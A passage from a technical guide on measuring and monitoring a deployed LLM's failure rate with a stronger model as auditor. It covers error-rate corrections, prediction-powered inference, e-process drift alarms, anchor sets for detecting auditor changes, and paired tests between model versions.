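Here the student's corrected accuracy is (0.908 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.77, or 92%. The auditor's errors also scale every change in accuracy by the denominator, 0.77, so if the student's accuracy falls by 4 points, the reported figure falls by only about 3.1.

Auditor bias, the average difference between the auditor's scores and ground truth, is −1.2 points in this example. It would be convenient to measure it once and add 1.2 points to every later report, but the bias depends on how accurate the student is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of mistake cancel at a true accuracy of

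(1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁)

which is 87% for this auditor. It understates the accuracy of better students and overstates that of worse ones. If the student declined to 80%, the auditor would report 81.6%.

### Estimating the auditor's error rates

The correction dates back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 on screening tests. To use it, the shop needs values for q₁ and q₀, which it can estimate from a calibration set of answers that both the auditor and trusted people have judged. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for chance in both the audit and the calibration set. If the auditor scores N answers, and the calibration set holds m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is about

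[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term shrinks as the auditor scores more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. The margin is still 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 1,000 audits and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin is 4.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a perfect auditor. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which widens the interval slightly.

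An even split isn't the best use of 200 labels. When q₀ and q₁ are close to 1, the interval is shortest at about

m₀ = (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] · m₁

Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates for this formula. In the example, the formula assigns 41 labels to wrong answers and 159 to correct ones, and the margin falls to 4.1 points. Correct answers get most of the labels because they make up most of the traffic, so a small error in q₁ matters more than a larger one in q₀.

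However, the shop can't pick out 41 wrong answers in advance, because it learns which answers are wrong only by paying people to check. If it looked for them among the answers that the auditor had failed, it would overestimate q₀. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 16 wrong ones and give a margin of 4.3 points, which is nearly as good.

Human labels alone can also give a smaller margin of error than the corrected audit. If the shop ignored the auditor and counted the correct answers among those 200 random ones, its margin would be 3.8 points. With these error rates, the auditor would have to score about 4,100 answers before the corrected audit had a smaller margin than that, and even scoring an unlimited number would reduce the margin only to 3.6 points.

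Lee and colleagues found this problem with real judges. They tested seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

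### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It averages the auditor's scores over many answers, then adds the average error that people find in a small sample. Write s for the true score of an answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and s̃ for the auditor's score. With N answers that only the auditor has scored and m that people have labelled as well, the estimate is

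θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃_j + (1/m) Σ (s_i − s̃_i)

Suppose the auditor passes 908 of 1,000 answers. On 200 others it passes 182, while people pass 184. The correction is 2/200, or 1 point, and the estimate is 91.8%. It is unbiased however poor the auditor is, provided that the labelled answers come from the same traffic as the rest. Its variance is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/m

The human labels now only need to measure the difference between the two scores, which is zero for most answers. In the example, that difference has a variance of 0.043, compared with 0.074 for the true scores.

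If the auditor is bad enough, the difference varies more than the truth does, and the auditor makes the estimate worse. A tuned version avoids this by giving the auditor's scores a weight λ:

θ̂_λ = (1/m) Σ s_i + λ [ (1/N) Σ s̃_j − (1/m) Σ s̃_i ]

A weight of 0 ignores the auditor, and a weight of 1 gives back the plain version. The best weight is Cov(s, s̃) / [(1 + m/N) Var(s̃)], or about 0.57 in the example. With 200 random human labels, the methods compare as follows:

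| Method | Margin with 1,000 auditor scores | Margin with unlimited auditor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone, uncorrected | 1.8 points, around a figure 1.2 too low | 0 points, around a figure 1.2 too low |
| Human labels alone | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Correction with q₁ and q₀ | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The order of the last three rows holds beyond this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples even the plain prediction-powered estimate has strictly smaller variance than the correction with q₁ and q₀.

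The older correction, which uses q₁ and q₀, is better than prediction-powered inference when the human labels are out of date. Suppose the shop labelled its 200 answers while the student was 92% accurate, and the student has since fallen to 80%. The auditor now reports 81.6%. Prediction-powered inference adds the old error of 1.2 points and gets 82.8%, while the older correction gets 80%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the older correction stays unbiased after such a shift, as long as the auditor's error rates on right and wrong answers haven't changed.

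That condition could easily fail. A student may get worse by making a new kind of mistake that the auditor is less likely to notice, and q₀ then falls without warning. It is safer to label a few fresh, randomly chosen answers in every period and use the prediction-powered estimate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a procedure for this that randomly selects which arriving items go to a person, within a long-run budget.

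Human labels made a large difference when *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine-translation systems on real data. Nominal 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine the model's scores with human labels, contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human labels alone.

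Merad and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 568 conversations from R-Judge, a benchmark of risky behaviour by AI assistants. The model labelled 65.5% of them risky, while human experts labelled 52.5% risky. With prediction-powered inference, 100 expert labels combined with the model's labels estimated the risky share as precisely as 143 to 157 expert labels alone. Stratifying by subject area worked best, slightly better than sampling by the model's stated confidence.

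All of these intervals become unreliable when there are few labels. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per slice or batch. With fewer, they recommend a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Gao and colleagues found that the standard prediction-powered test can produce too many false positives in small samples. This is a concern for the shop even with 200 labels, because only about 16 of them will mark wrong answers.

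*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts skipping human labels entirely for low-stakes uses with well-defined criteria, but not for areas such as safety or mental health. An operator that only wants a rough idea of which help pages need rewriting could probably do without the labels, but it needs them if it reports an accuracy figure to anyone.

### How many human labels can an auditor save?

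Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the largest possible saving. Let r be the correlation between the auditor's scores and the truth. Even with unlimited auditor scores, each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels. The tuned estimate reaches this limit, and Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores no other unbiased method based on the same scores can beat it. For the shop's auditor,

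r² = θ(1 − θ)(q₀ + q₁ − 1)² / [p(1 − p)] ≈ 0.52

so the factor is about 2.1. For a margin of 2 points, the shop needs about 340 human labels instead of 710. Adding auditor scores can't reduce that number any further.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that r² is at most one half when the auditor's verdicts are correct no more often than the student's answers, so the saving is at most twofold. Roughly, this is because the auditor then makes at least as many mistakes as the student, and its mistakes hide the student's failures it is supposed to count.

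A more accurate auditor can save more labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the student, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. The shop's auditor misjudges 4.4% of answers and the student gets about 8% wrong, so the factor could be as high as 3.7, but it is actually 2.1. Similarly, an auditor that is right 92% of the time, exactly as often as the student, could in theory save half the labels. But if it passes 95% of correct answers and catches 57.5% of wrong ones, the factor is only 1.3.

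Savings were modest in the experiments too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, pass-or-fail verdicts from leading models of 2024 saved more than half the labels only when those models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 saved less than half even when it judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbot replies, GPT-4 saved nearly half at best. Using the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts helped a little, and Llama 3.1 405B then saved slightly more than half when it judged Llama 3 70B.

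These results are less discouraging for a deployed student than for a new frontier model. Dorner and colleagues mainly considered models that may be better than any available judge, whereas the shop deliberately runs a weak model and can buy a strong auditor. An auditor given the return policy also has an easier task than the judge on MMLU, which had to answer each question itself. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that larger savings are possible when checking is much easier than answering, and that efficient evaluation of cheap models is still useful.

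A shop that is choosing an auditor should compare error rates on its own traffic. For the 92%-accurate student, the results would be:

| Correct answers passed (q₁) | Wrong answers caught (q₀) | Value of one human label | Human labels for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | No auditor | 1.0 | 710 |
| 97% | 80% | 2.1 | 340 |
| 97% | 95% | 3.0 | 230 |
| 99% | 80% | 3.1 | 230 |
| 99% | 95% | 6.0 | 120 |

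Cutting false alarms from 3% to 1% saves as many labels as raising the catch rate from 80% to 95%, because there are more than eleven correct answers for every wrong one. A team collecting mistakes for retraining would care more about the catch rate. But if the aim is to estimate the failure rate accurately, an auditor that often flags correct answers is a poor choice, even if it finds many real errors.

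The saving also depends on the student's accuracy. With the original auditor, it is a factor of 2.7 for a student that is 80% accurate, 2.1 at 92%, and 1.5 at 97%. Each successful round of retraining therefore makes the same auditor less useful for measurement, so the operator has to find a better auditor or rely more on people.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

People usually vouch for a model judge by citing its agreement rate, the share of answers on which it matches human verdicts. The shop's auditor has a rate of 95.6%, but an auditor that approved every answer without reading it would still agree with people 92% of the time, and it would miss every error the student made.

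Dorner and colleagues prove that an auditor with an agreement rate of a can overstate or understate the student's accuracy by up to 1 − a. If the student's true accuracy is 92%, an auditor with 95.6% agreement would report 96.4% if all its mistakes were wrong answers that it passed, or 87.6% if they were all good answers that it failed.

An auditor can be unbiased and still useless. Suppose people would fail 8% of the student's answers, and the auditor fails a random 8% regardless of content. It reports the right accuracy and agrees with people about 85% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about the student, so it would report the same accuracy if the student got worse.

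Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement as an alternative, which is the average of q₁ and q₀. It is 50% for both the auditor that approves everything and the one that fails answers at random, and 88.5% for the shop's auditor. Balanced agreement can identify a useless auditor, but it doesn't reliably rank good ones. In the table above, the auditor with 97% and 95% scores 96%, and the one with 99% and 80% scores only 89.5%, yet they save about the same number of labels. A shop with a calibration set can calculate r directly instead.

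The bias can also differ between two students, which matters when the shop compares a retrained model with the old one. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026) warns that a judge's systematic errors vary with the system under evaluation, so they may not cancel out. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that, in the worst case, an auditor with 95.6% agreement on both students can rank them reliably only if their true accuracies differ by more than 8.7 points. A model that is already 92% accurate can gain at most 8 points from retraining, so the shop needs human labels for both versions.

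## How is a real decline told apart from noise and from a change in the auditor?

Suppose the online shop tolerates a failure rate of 5%. With 1,000 audits a day, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about 0.7 percentage points, so 4.3% on Monday and 5.7% on Tuesday need not mean the student model has changed. A standard significance test allows for this noise, and at the usual 5% level it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That false-alarm rate applies to a single test, but a monitoring system tests again every day or after every new score.

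GLIDE's *Monitors*, a page of the software library's user guide, gives the chance of at least one false alarm after t independent tests as

1 − (1 − α)^t

where α is the error rate of each test. At 5%, the chance reaches 51% after 14 daily tests and 79% after 30. If each test reuses all the earlier scores, the chance grows more slowly but still approaches certainty. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that hallucinates at a constant rate of 28%, when its operator tolerates 30%. A fresh test every week raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

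### A bet against "at most 5%"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the shop can check after every score without raising the risk of a false alarm. To compute it, the shop starts with an imaginary $1 and repeatedly bets that the failure rate is above 5%. Every failed answer doubles the money, and every correct answer multiplies it by 0.947. If the money ever reaches $20, the system raises an alarm.

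At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so the bets are fair and the shop can't expect to gain. At a lower failure rate, it can expect to lose. Write W_t for the money after t audits. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then gives

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≥ 1) ≤ α

With α = 5%, 1/α is 20. As long as the failure rate stays at or below 5%, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the shop keeps auditing. This is because no rule for quitting can raise the shop's expected money above $1. If the shop quits as soon as it has $20, it can therefore end up with $20 at most one time in 20.

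If the failure rate p is well above 5%, the money tends to grow. Its logarithm rises with each audit by an average of

g = p·ln 2 + (1 − p)·ln 0.947

The logarithm of the money has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, before the alarm goes off. If it rises by g per audit on average, that takes roughly 3.0/g audits. At a failure rate of 10%, g is 0.0207 and the alarm takes about 145 audits on average. At 8%, g is 0.0057 and the alarm takes about 525. The real averages are slightly longer because the last failure usually pushes the money above $20 instead of exactly to $20.

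These multipliers suit a failure rate of 10%, since 2 is 10% divided by 5% and 0.947 is 90% divided by 95%. They are poor at detecting smaller declines. At 7%, the money tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. Multipliers of 1.6 and 0.968, which suit a rate of 8%, would cut the wait at 8% from 525 audits to about 370. Nobody knows the size of a decline in advance, so GLIDE averages the money over many sizes of bet. Other methods adjust the bet to past scores, which preserves the guarantee as long as they set each bet before seeing the score it applies to.

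The bets also have to be fair given everything that happened before. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that successive interactions with a deployed model depend on each other, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed their results back in. If the shop samples ten turns from one conversation that went wrong, it counts a single fault as ten failures. Auditing at most one turn per conversation reduces this problem.

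The guarantee can also fail when an operator estimates the multipliers from data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) tested monitors that check a single answer while a model is writing it. On mathematics problems with one of the two models, one e-process with learned multipliers exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A simple threshold on the verifier's score stayed within its limits and caught wrong answers earlier. Tracking a failure rate for months is a different task, but this result shows that an e-process isn't always better than a simple threshold.

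### Declines that follow a good spell

The 145 audits assume that the student is already failing 10% of the time when the betting starts. In practice, a decline usually follows weeks of good service, during which the shop has been losing money on its bets. At a steady failure rate of 5%, 1,000 audits typically reduce $1 to less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. If the rate then rises to 10%, the shop first has to win back its losses, and the alarm takes about 950 audits instead of 145.

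One remedy is to reset the money to $1 whenever it falls below that, which is the idea behind the CUSUM chart that Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection. The guarantee then applies to the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least c audits if the alarm is set at c dollars. A team that wants at most about one false alarm a month, or one per 30,000 audits, would set the alarm at $30,000. It would then detect a rise to 10% within about 500 audits, which is half a day's sample.

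Xie describes the choice of threshold as the basic trade-off in change detection, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. Xie also lists other things that can change besides the requests and the model, including the retrieved documents, the tools and the refusal policy. An alarm on the failure rate doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

### Alarms for small slices

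A failure rate for all traffic can hide a large rise in failures in one slice. If a slice with 1% of the traffic goes from 5% to 50% failures, the total rises by only 0.45 points, from 5% to 5.45%, which is less than the ordinary daily noise. An e-process on the total would need about 14,000 audits, or two weeks, to detect this change, even with multipliers chosen for exactly this change. With the multipliers of 2 and 0.947, it would probably never raise an alarm.

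An e-process run on the slice alone would need about ten audits, which the slice gets in a day. Milder faults take much longer to show at this rate, about two weeks for a rise to 10% and more than seven weeks for a rise to 8%.

Separate monitors bring back the problem of multiple tests. With 20 slices and a 5% risk of false alarm in each, the risk of at least one could reach 64% if the slices are independent. The usual solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of slices, so each slice gets 0.25% and its alarm threshold rises from $20 to $400.

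| Failure rate in the slice | Audits if the shop monitors one slice (alarm at $20) | Audits if it monitors 20 slices (alarm at $400) | Days for 20 slices, at 10 audits a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| 20% | 31 | 63 | 6 |
| 10% | 145 | 290 | 29 |
| 8% | 525 | 1,050 | 105 |

Monitoring 20 slices doubles the delay. Adding more slices lengthens it only a little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. With 100 slices, detecting a rise to 10% would take about 370 audits instead of 290. The shop can also divide the 5% unevenly. If it gives half to refunds, the threshold is $40 for the refund alarm and $760 for each of the other 19, so the shop detects a fault in refunds sooner and faults elsewhere slightly later. But for small slices, the number of audits matters more than the threshold. With the 200 daily audits of the stratified sample described earlier,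 the 290 audits in the table would take a day and a half.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a decline in the helpfulness of creative-writing answers and compared a monitor that pooled all topics with separate monitors for each topic and criterion. When the strong model scored a fifth of all answers, the pooled monitor missed a severe decline in 68% of runs, and the separate monitors missed it in 12%. The pooled monitor missed a mild decline in every run, and the separate monitors missed it in half. Separate monitors still need enough scored answers. They missed the mild decline in 98% of runs when the strong model scored only a tenth of all answers.

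### Monitoring with a few human labels

So far, a failure has meant an answer that the auditor rejects. If the auditor is often wrong, the shop may be monitoring the wrong failure rate. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's scores with a few human labels, also works for monitoring.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply that correction to every batch of traffic and average the results since release. They raise an alarm when

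L_t > U₀ + ε

where L_t is a lower limit on the average failure rate so far, U₀ an upper limit on the rate before release, and ε the increase that the operator tolerates. L_t is valid at all times at once, so the operator can check it after every batch. Every batch must contain some trusted labels from the same traffic as its other items, and the measure of failure must have known bounds, such as 0 and 1. A poor labelling model only delays the alarm.

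In a language-model experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B answered benchmark questions, and from step 200 some of them were too hard for it. Each step supplied one question with a trusted label and 15 without. The average error rate crossed the tolerated level at step 280. Monitoring with the trusted labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps. Adding a larger model's labels cut the delay to about 220 steps. The quality of the labelling model made more difference, as the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

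Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, build the correction into each bet instead. Let m(·) be the multiplier for a success or a failure, ỹ the model's guess and y the truth. A person checks the item with probability π, and ξ is 1 if that happens and 0 if not. The new multiplier is

m(ỹ) + [m(y) − m(ỹ)] · ξ/π

Its average equals that of m(y), so the bets stay fair even if the guesses are bad. But it must never be negative, which limits how rarely people can check. If the model guesses "failure" and a person finds that the answer was correct, the shop's multipliers give 2 − 1.053/π, which is negative unless π is at least 53%. To check only 1% of answers, the shop would have to shrink its multipliers to about 1.0096 and 0.9995. Detecting a rise to 10% would then take about 6,000 requests even with perfect guesses, but people would check only 60 of them, compared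 with 145 if the shop used human labels alone.

Csillag and colleagues monitored a model that classifies forest types from map data, with true labels for 0.5% of the items. They gradually corrupted the labels to imitate drift. Their method raised an alarm much earlier than an e-process that used only the labelled items. A version that treated the guesses as true raised an alarm even earlier, but the error rate had not yet crossed the limit. An operator who treats the auditor's verdicts as ground truth also risks a false alarm.

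The GLIDE library includes one monitor that combines model scores with human labels and one that uses human labels alone. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* compares them on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches each. People label 40 of the 160 answers in each batch, and the allowed false-alarm rate is 20% over the whole stream. When nothing changed, repeated testing exceeded that rate before the end of the stream, while both monitors stayed close to zero. When the failure rate jumped by 12.5 to 22.5 points, the monitor with model scores detected the change more often and sooner than the one without them. Merad and colleagues found the same ranking in another simulation, which used a different formula for the limit and 50 labels in each batch of 500.

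These monitors stay close to zero with a budget of 20%, so they are more conservative than they need to be, which lengthens the delay. The simulated model scores also had a correlation of 0.85 with the truth, both before and after the jump. The correlation for the shop's auditor is about 0.72, and a real decline could lower it.

Gradual declines are harder still. In another simulation by GLIDE, people labelled 20 conversations a week, and the hallucination rate climbed from 28% to 63% over 30 weeks. It passed the tolerated 30% in week 18, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55%, even though its allowed false-alarm rate was a generous 30%. Part of the delay comes from averaging over all weeks since the start, so the good weeks dilute the bad ones. GLIDE's guide suggests averaging only the most recent batches. The repeated weekly test was not a good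 alternative, because it first raised an alarm in week 10, before the decline had begun.

### Has the student changed, or the auditor?

Fresh human labels in every batch also protect the estimate against a change in the auditor, because people find the auditor's new mistakes and the correction removes their effect. Many monitoring systems skip those labels and treat the strong model's scores as correct. If the vendor replaces the model behind the API, or an engineer rewrites the grading prompt, the scores can fall while the student answers as before. The team might withdraw a student that hasn't declined, or dismiss a real decline as a change in the auditor.

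Li separates the two cases with two e-processes. A cheap judge scores every answer, and the auditor scores a random sample of them (30% in the main experiments). The first e-process combines both sets of scores to test for a decline in the student, separately for each topic and grading criterion. It uses the prediction-powered method of Csillag and colleagues, with the auditor replacing the human labeller.

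The other e-process watches the auditor. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed anchor set of 200 answers. After every fifth live answer, the auditor re-scores one anchor, drawn at random. The anchors and their labels never change, so a decline in the student cannot affect these scores. If the auditor's score y and the human label h both run from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap between them is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

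The original auditor's average gap, q, is the baseline. To test whether the auditor has become harsher, the e-process multiplies its value by 1 + λ(q − g) after each anchor, where g is the gap on that anchor and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. If people gave an anchor 0.75 and the auditor now gives it 0.5, then g is 0.375 and the multiplier is 1.125. A parallel process with the opposite sign tests whether the auditor has become more lenient.

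A harsher auditor can set off both alarms, and the student's alarm may come first. The design therefore includes a guard window, a number of further answers that the system waits for before it blames the student. There are three possible verdicts:

- None: neither alarm has fired.
- Judge: the anchor alarm fired before the student alarm, or within the guard window after it, or on its own.
- System: the student alarm fired, and the guard window passed without an anchor alarm.

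If only the student has changed, a false "judge" verdict requires a false alarm on the anchors. Li limits that risk to 10%. A longer guard window delays the verdict on the student but doesn't increase the risk.

### How well the anchors worked

Li used stored scores and human ratings for two sets of 1,498 texts, one of assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries (TL;DR). The auditor was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cheap judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition, each with 1,200 items and a change after the first 300.

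In one test, the auditor was silently replaced with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the assistant answers, the anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs, typically about 500 items after it happened. On the summaries, they detected it in 50 of 60 runs and gave no verdict in the other 10. With only 50 anchors, re-scored every 20 items, the detection rate was 7% on both sets. The system never attributed the change to the student in these runs, but this was an easy test of attribution because the student monitor looks only for falling scores, and a more lenient auditor raises them.

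A stricter grading prompt was a better test, because it lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on the assistant answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries. Li ran this test 60 times with an unchanged student and 60 times with a student that had also declined. "Judge" counted as the correct verdict in both cases.

| Guard window | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
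| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The larger shift on the summaries was easier to attribute because the anchor alarm fired sooner. With the smaller anchor budget, the system usually attributed an artificial drop of 0.25 in the auditor's scores to the student, which had not changed. This error occurred in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. A team that monitors the student more closely therefore also has to re-score anchors more often, or wait longer before it acts.

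Li also applied a common alternative to the same anchor scores, a test at the 5% level repeated on a rolling window. Among unchanged streams, it raised false alarms on 75% of those with assistant answers and 67% of those with summaries, compared with 3% of both for the e-process. The rolling test reacted faster to real changes, but an operator couldn't have known which of its alarms to believe. A classical change detector (Page–Hinkley), with a threshold set on separate unchanged streams, kept its false alarms to 8% or less. However, it caught the more lenient auditor in only 8% of runs on the assistant answers and 40% on the summaries.

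The results were weaker for real declines in the student. On the assistant answers, the system correctly attributed the decline to the student in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the auditor in two. On the summaries, it was correct in 56 of 60 runs.

### What it costs, and where it can go wrong

The main configuration costs about 0.64 times as much as having the auditor score every answer. The cheap judge contributes 0.125, the auditor's 30% sample 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. The guard window of 300 that produced the 110 correct verdicts raises the total to between 0.68 and 0.71. Li also describes a mode that costs 0.21, in which the auditor scores few answers until evidence of a decline builds up, but this mode misses most declines in the student.

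All of these figures are far above the shop's budget, since auditing 1% of the traffic costs about 0.01 on the same scale. But the anchors don't depend on the rest of the system, so the shop could adopt them alone. With one anchor every five items, a delay of 500 items means about 100 anchor scores were enough to reveal a subtle change of version. The shop's auditor grades 1,000 answers for $40, so 100 anchors a day would add about $4.

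The student's declines were semi-synthetic. After the change, Li drew the answers in one category from those that the auditor had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. This is a hard case for the cheap judge, but it doesn't show how often such declines occur or how they develop in a live product. The chance of detecting a decline ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the combination of topic and criterion. All streams were the same length and changed at the same point.

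When both alarms fire close together, the system always attributes the change to the judge. Li reasons that nobody can trust the student alarm once the auditor has changed. This is sensible, but in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts, the student had declined too and the verdict did not report it. An operator who sees a "judge" verdict should treat the student's condition as unknown until people have checked some recent answers.

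Anchor labels can also go out of date. Suppose the shop's anchors include replies that people marked as correct for citing the 30-day return window. If the window shrinks to 14 days, an auditor with the new policy will reject those replies, and the anchor alarm will fire even though the auditor is working properly. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The shop could also store each anchor with the policy in force when people labelled it, and have the auditor grade it against that policy. Li's anchor process also pools all topics, so it has less power to detect an auditor that has changed on only one of them, such as questions about code.

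### Comparing two versions on the same questions

When the shop knows that something has changed, such as when the student's vendor announces an update, it can give the old and new versions the same questions and compare their answers. It doesn't have to wait for live failures to add up.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a form of McNemar's 1947 test to tell a real decline from noise. The test ignores questions that both versions of the model get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number that only the old version gets right, and c the number that only the new one gets right. If the versions are equally good, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to count toward b or c, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often b + c tosses would give at least b heads.

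Suppose the old version answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 900. A one-sided test that treats the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 6%, which is not significant at the 5% level. But if only the old version is right on 35 questions and only the new one is right on 15, the one-sided paired test gives about 0.3%. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

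An unchanged model can give different answers to the same questions. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then repeated the run on the same setup, on different hardware, and with different serving software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, because tiny rounding differences can alter the text a model writes. Their statistical test flagged none of these runs, but it did flag a version of the model that used less precise numbers for part of its computation, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points (p = 0.00002).

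Kübler and colleagues report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but this result is less secure. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and counted a decline if any of the three was below 5%. They acknowledge that this rule could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

Their analysis also suggests that leaving questions that never flip out of a test set would save money, since they add nothing to the comparison. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions never flipped. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model produced. A team should be careful about applying this to a retrained student, because compression changes a model only slightly, whereas retraining can make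 it get questions wrong that it used to get right every time. A shortened set also can't measure the student's overall accuracy.

### When a fixed test set helps

With a fixed test set, the student answers the same questions again, unlike with an anchor set, where the auditor rescores the same answers. If a program can check the student's new answers against stored solutions, a change in the auditor can't affect the result. If the auditor has to grade them, it should grade the answers from both versions of the student on the same day and with the same prompt.

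A fixed set can reveal a damaged student within an hour, before the student has served many customers. It can also contain 200 questions for a slice that gets ten live audits a day. But it is a poor test of requests that nobody anticipated, such as the first messages in Portuguese, and its stored solutions become wrong when the return window changes. Live audits cover both cases. Running the set every night also brings back the problem of repeated testing. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% over a month, the shop could raise an alarm only when a night's p-value is below 0.17%.

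Together, the three sources narrow down the cause of a rise in live failures, assuming that a program checks the fixed test set:

| Live failure rate | Fixed test set | Anchor set | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Unchanged | Unchanged | Different requests, or new correct answers |
| Up | Worse | Unchanged | The student, its prompt or its tools |
| Up | Unchanged | Changed | The auditor |
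| Up | Worse | Changed | Both the student and the auditor |

The table can mislead if the test setup differs from the live one. Suppose a payment tool starts returning dates in a new format, but the fixed test set uses stored tool results. The student's score on that set will look unchanged while the student fails real customers. The shop should therefore run at least some of its test questions through the live tools.

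## Which errors does the stronger model miss?

The online shop's auditor catches 80% of the student's wrong answers, so it misses about 16 in every 1,000 audits. A statistical correction with human labels can account for those 16 in the failure rate, but it doesn't show what they have in common. If the auditor always misses the same kind of mistake, that mistake never enters the retraining set and the student keeps making it. An anchor set can't reveal it either, because anchors only show whether the auditor has changed.

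Researchers have studied four reasons the stronger model misses errors. It may lack the evidence, share the student's mistake, favour a student that learned from a related model, or be out of date.

### Missing evidence

Some wrong answers can look correct to a judge that hasn't seen the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this information. A model judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed to a price in them of $100 to $300 per square foot.

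Kumar and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets. A "blind" judge saw an answer without the material it had to respect, and an "informed" judge, with the same model and prompt, saw both. They measured balanced accuracy, which works like the balanced agreement described earlier, so guessing scores 50%. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% blind and 77.5% to 79.5% informed. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of judge changed the blind score by at most 2.2 points, while seeing the document added about 20, so a more capable auditor doesn't solve this problem.

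Missing evidence also causes false alarms. On news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. These two results are less certain than the comparison on claims, because another model had to decide whether each complaint matched a marked error.

The judge made more false complaints when it had the wrong document than when it had none. It made 20.9 per error-free answer when the document belonged to a different question, 12.4 when it had no document, and 7.5 when it had the right one. An auditor that retrieves another customer's order could therefore do worse than one with no order.

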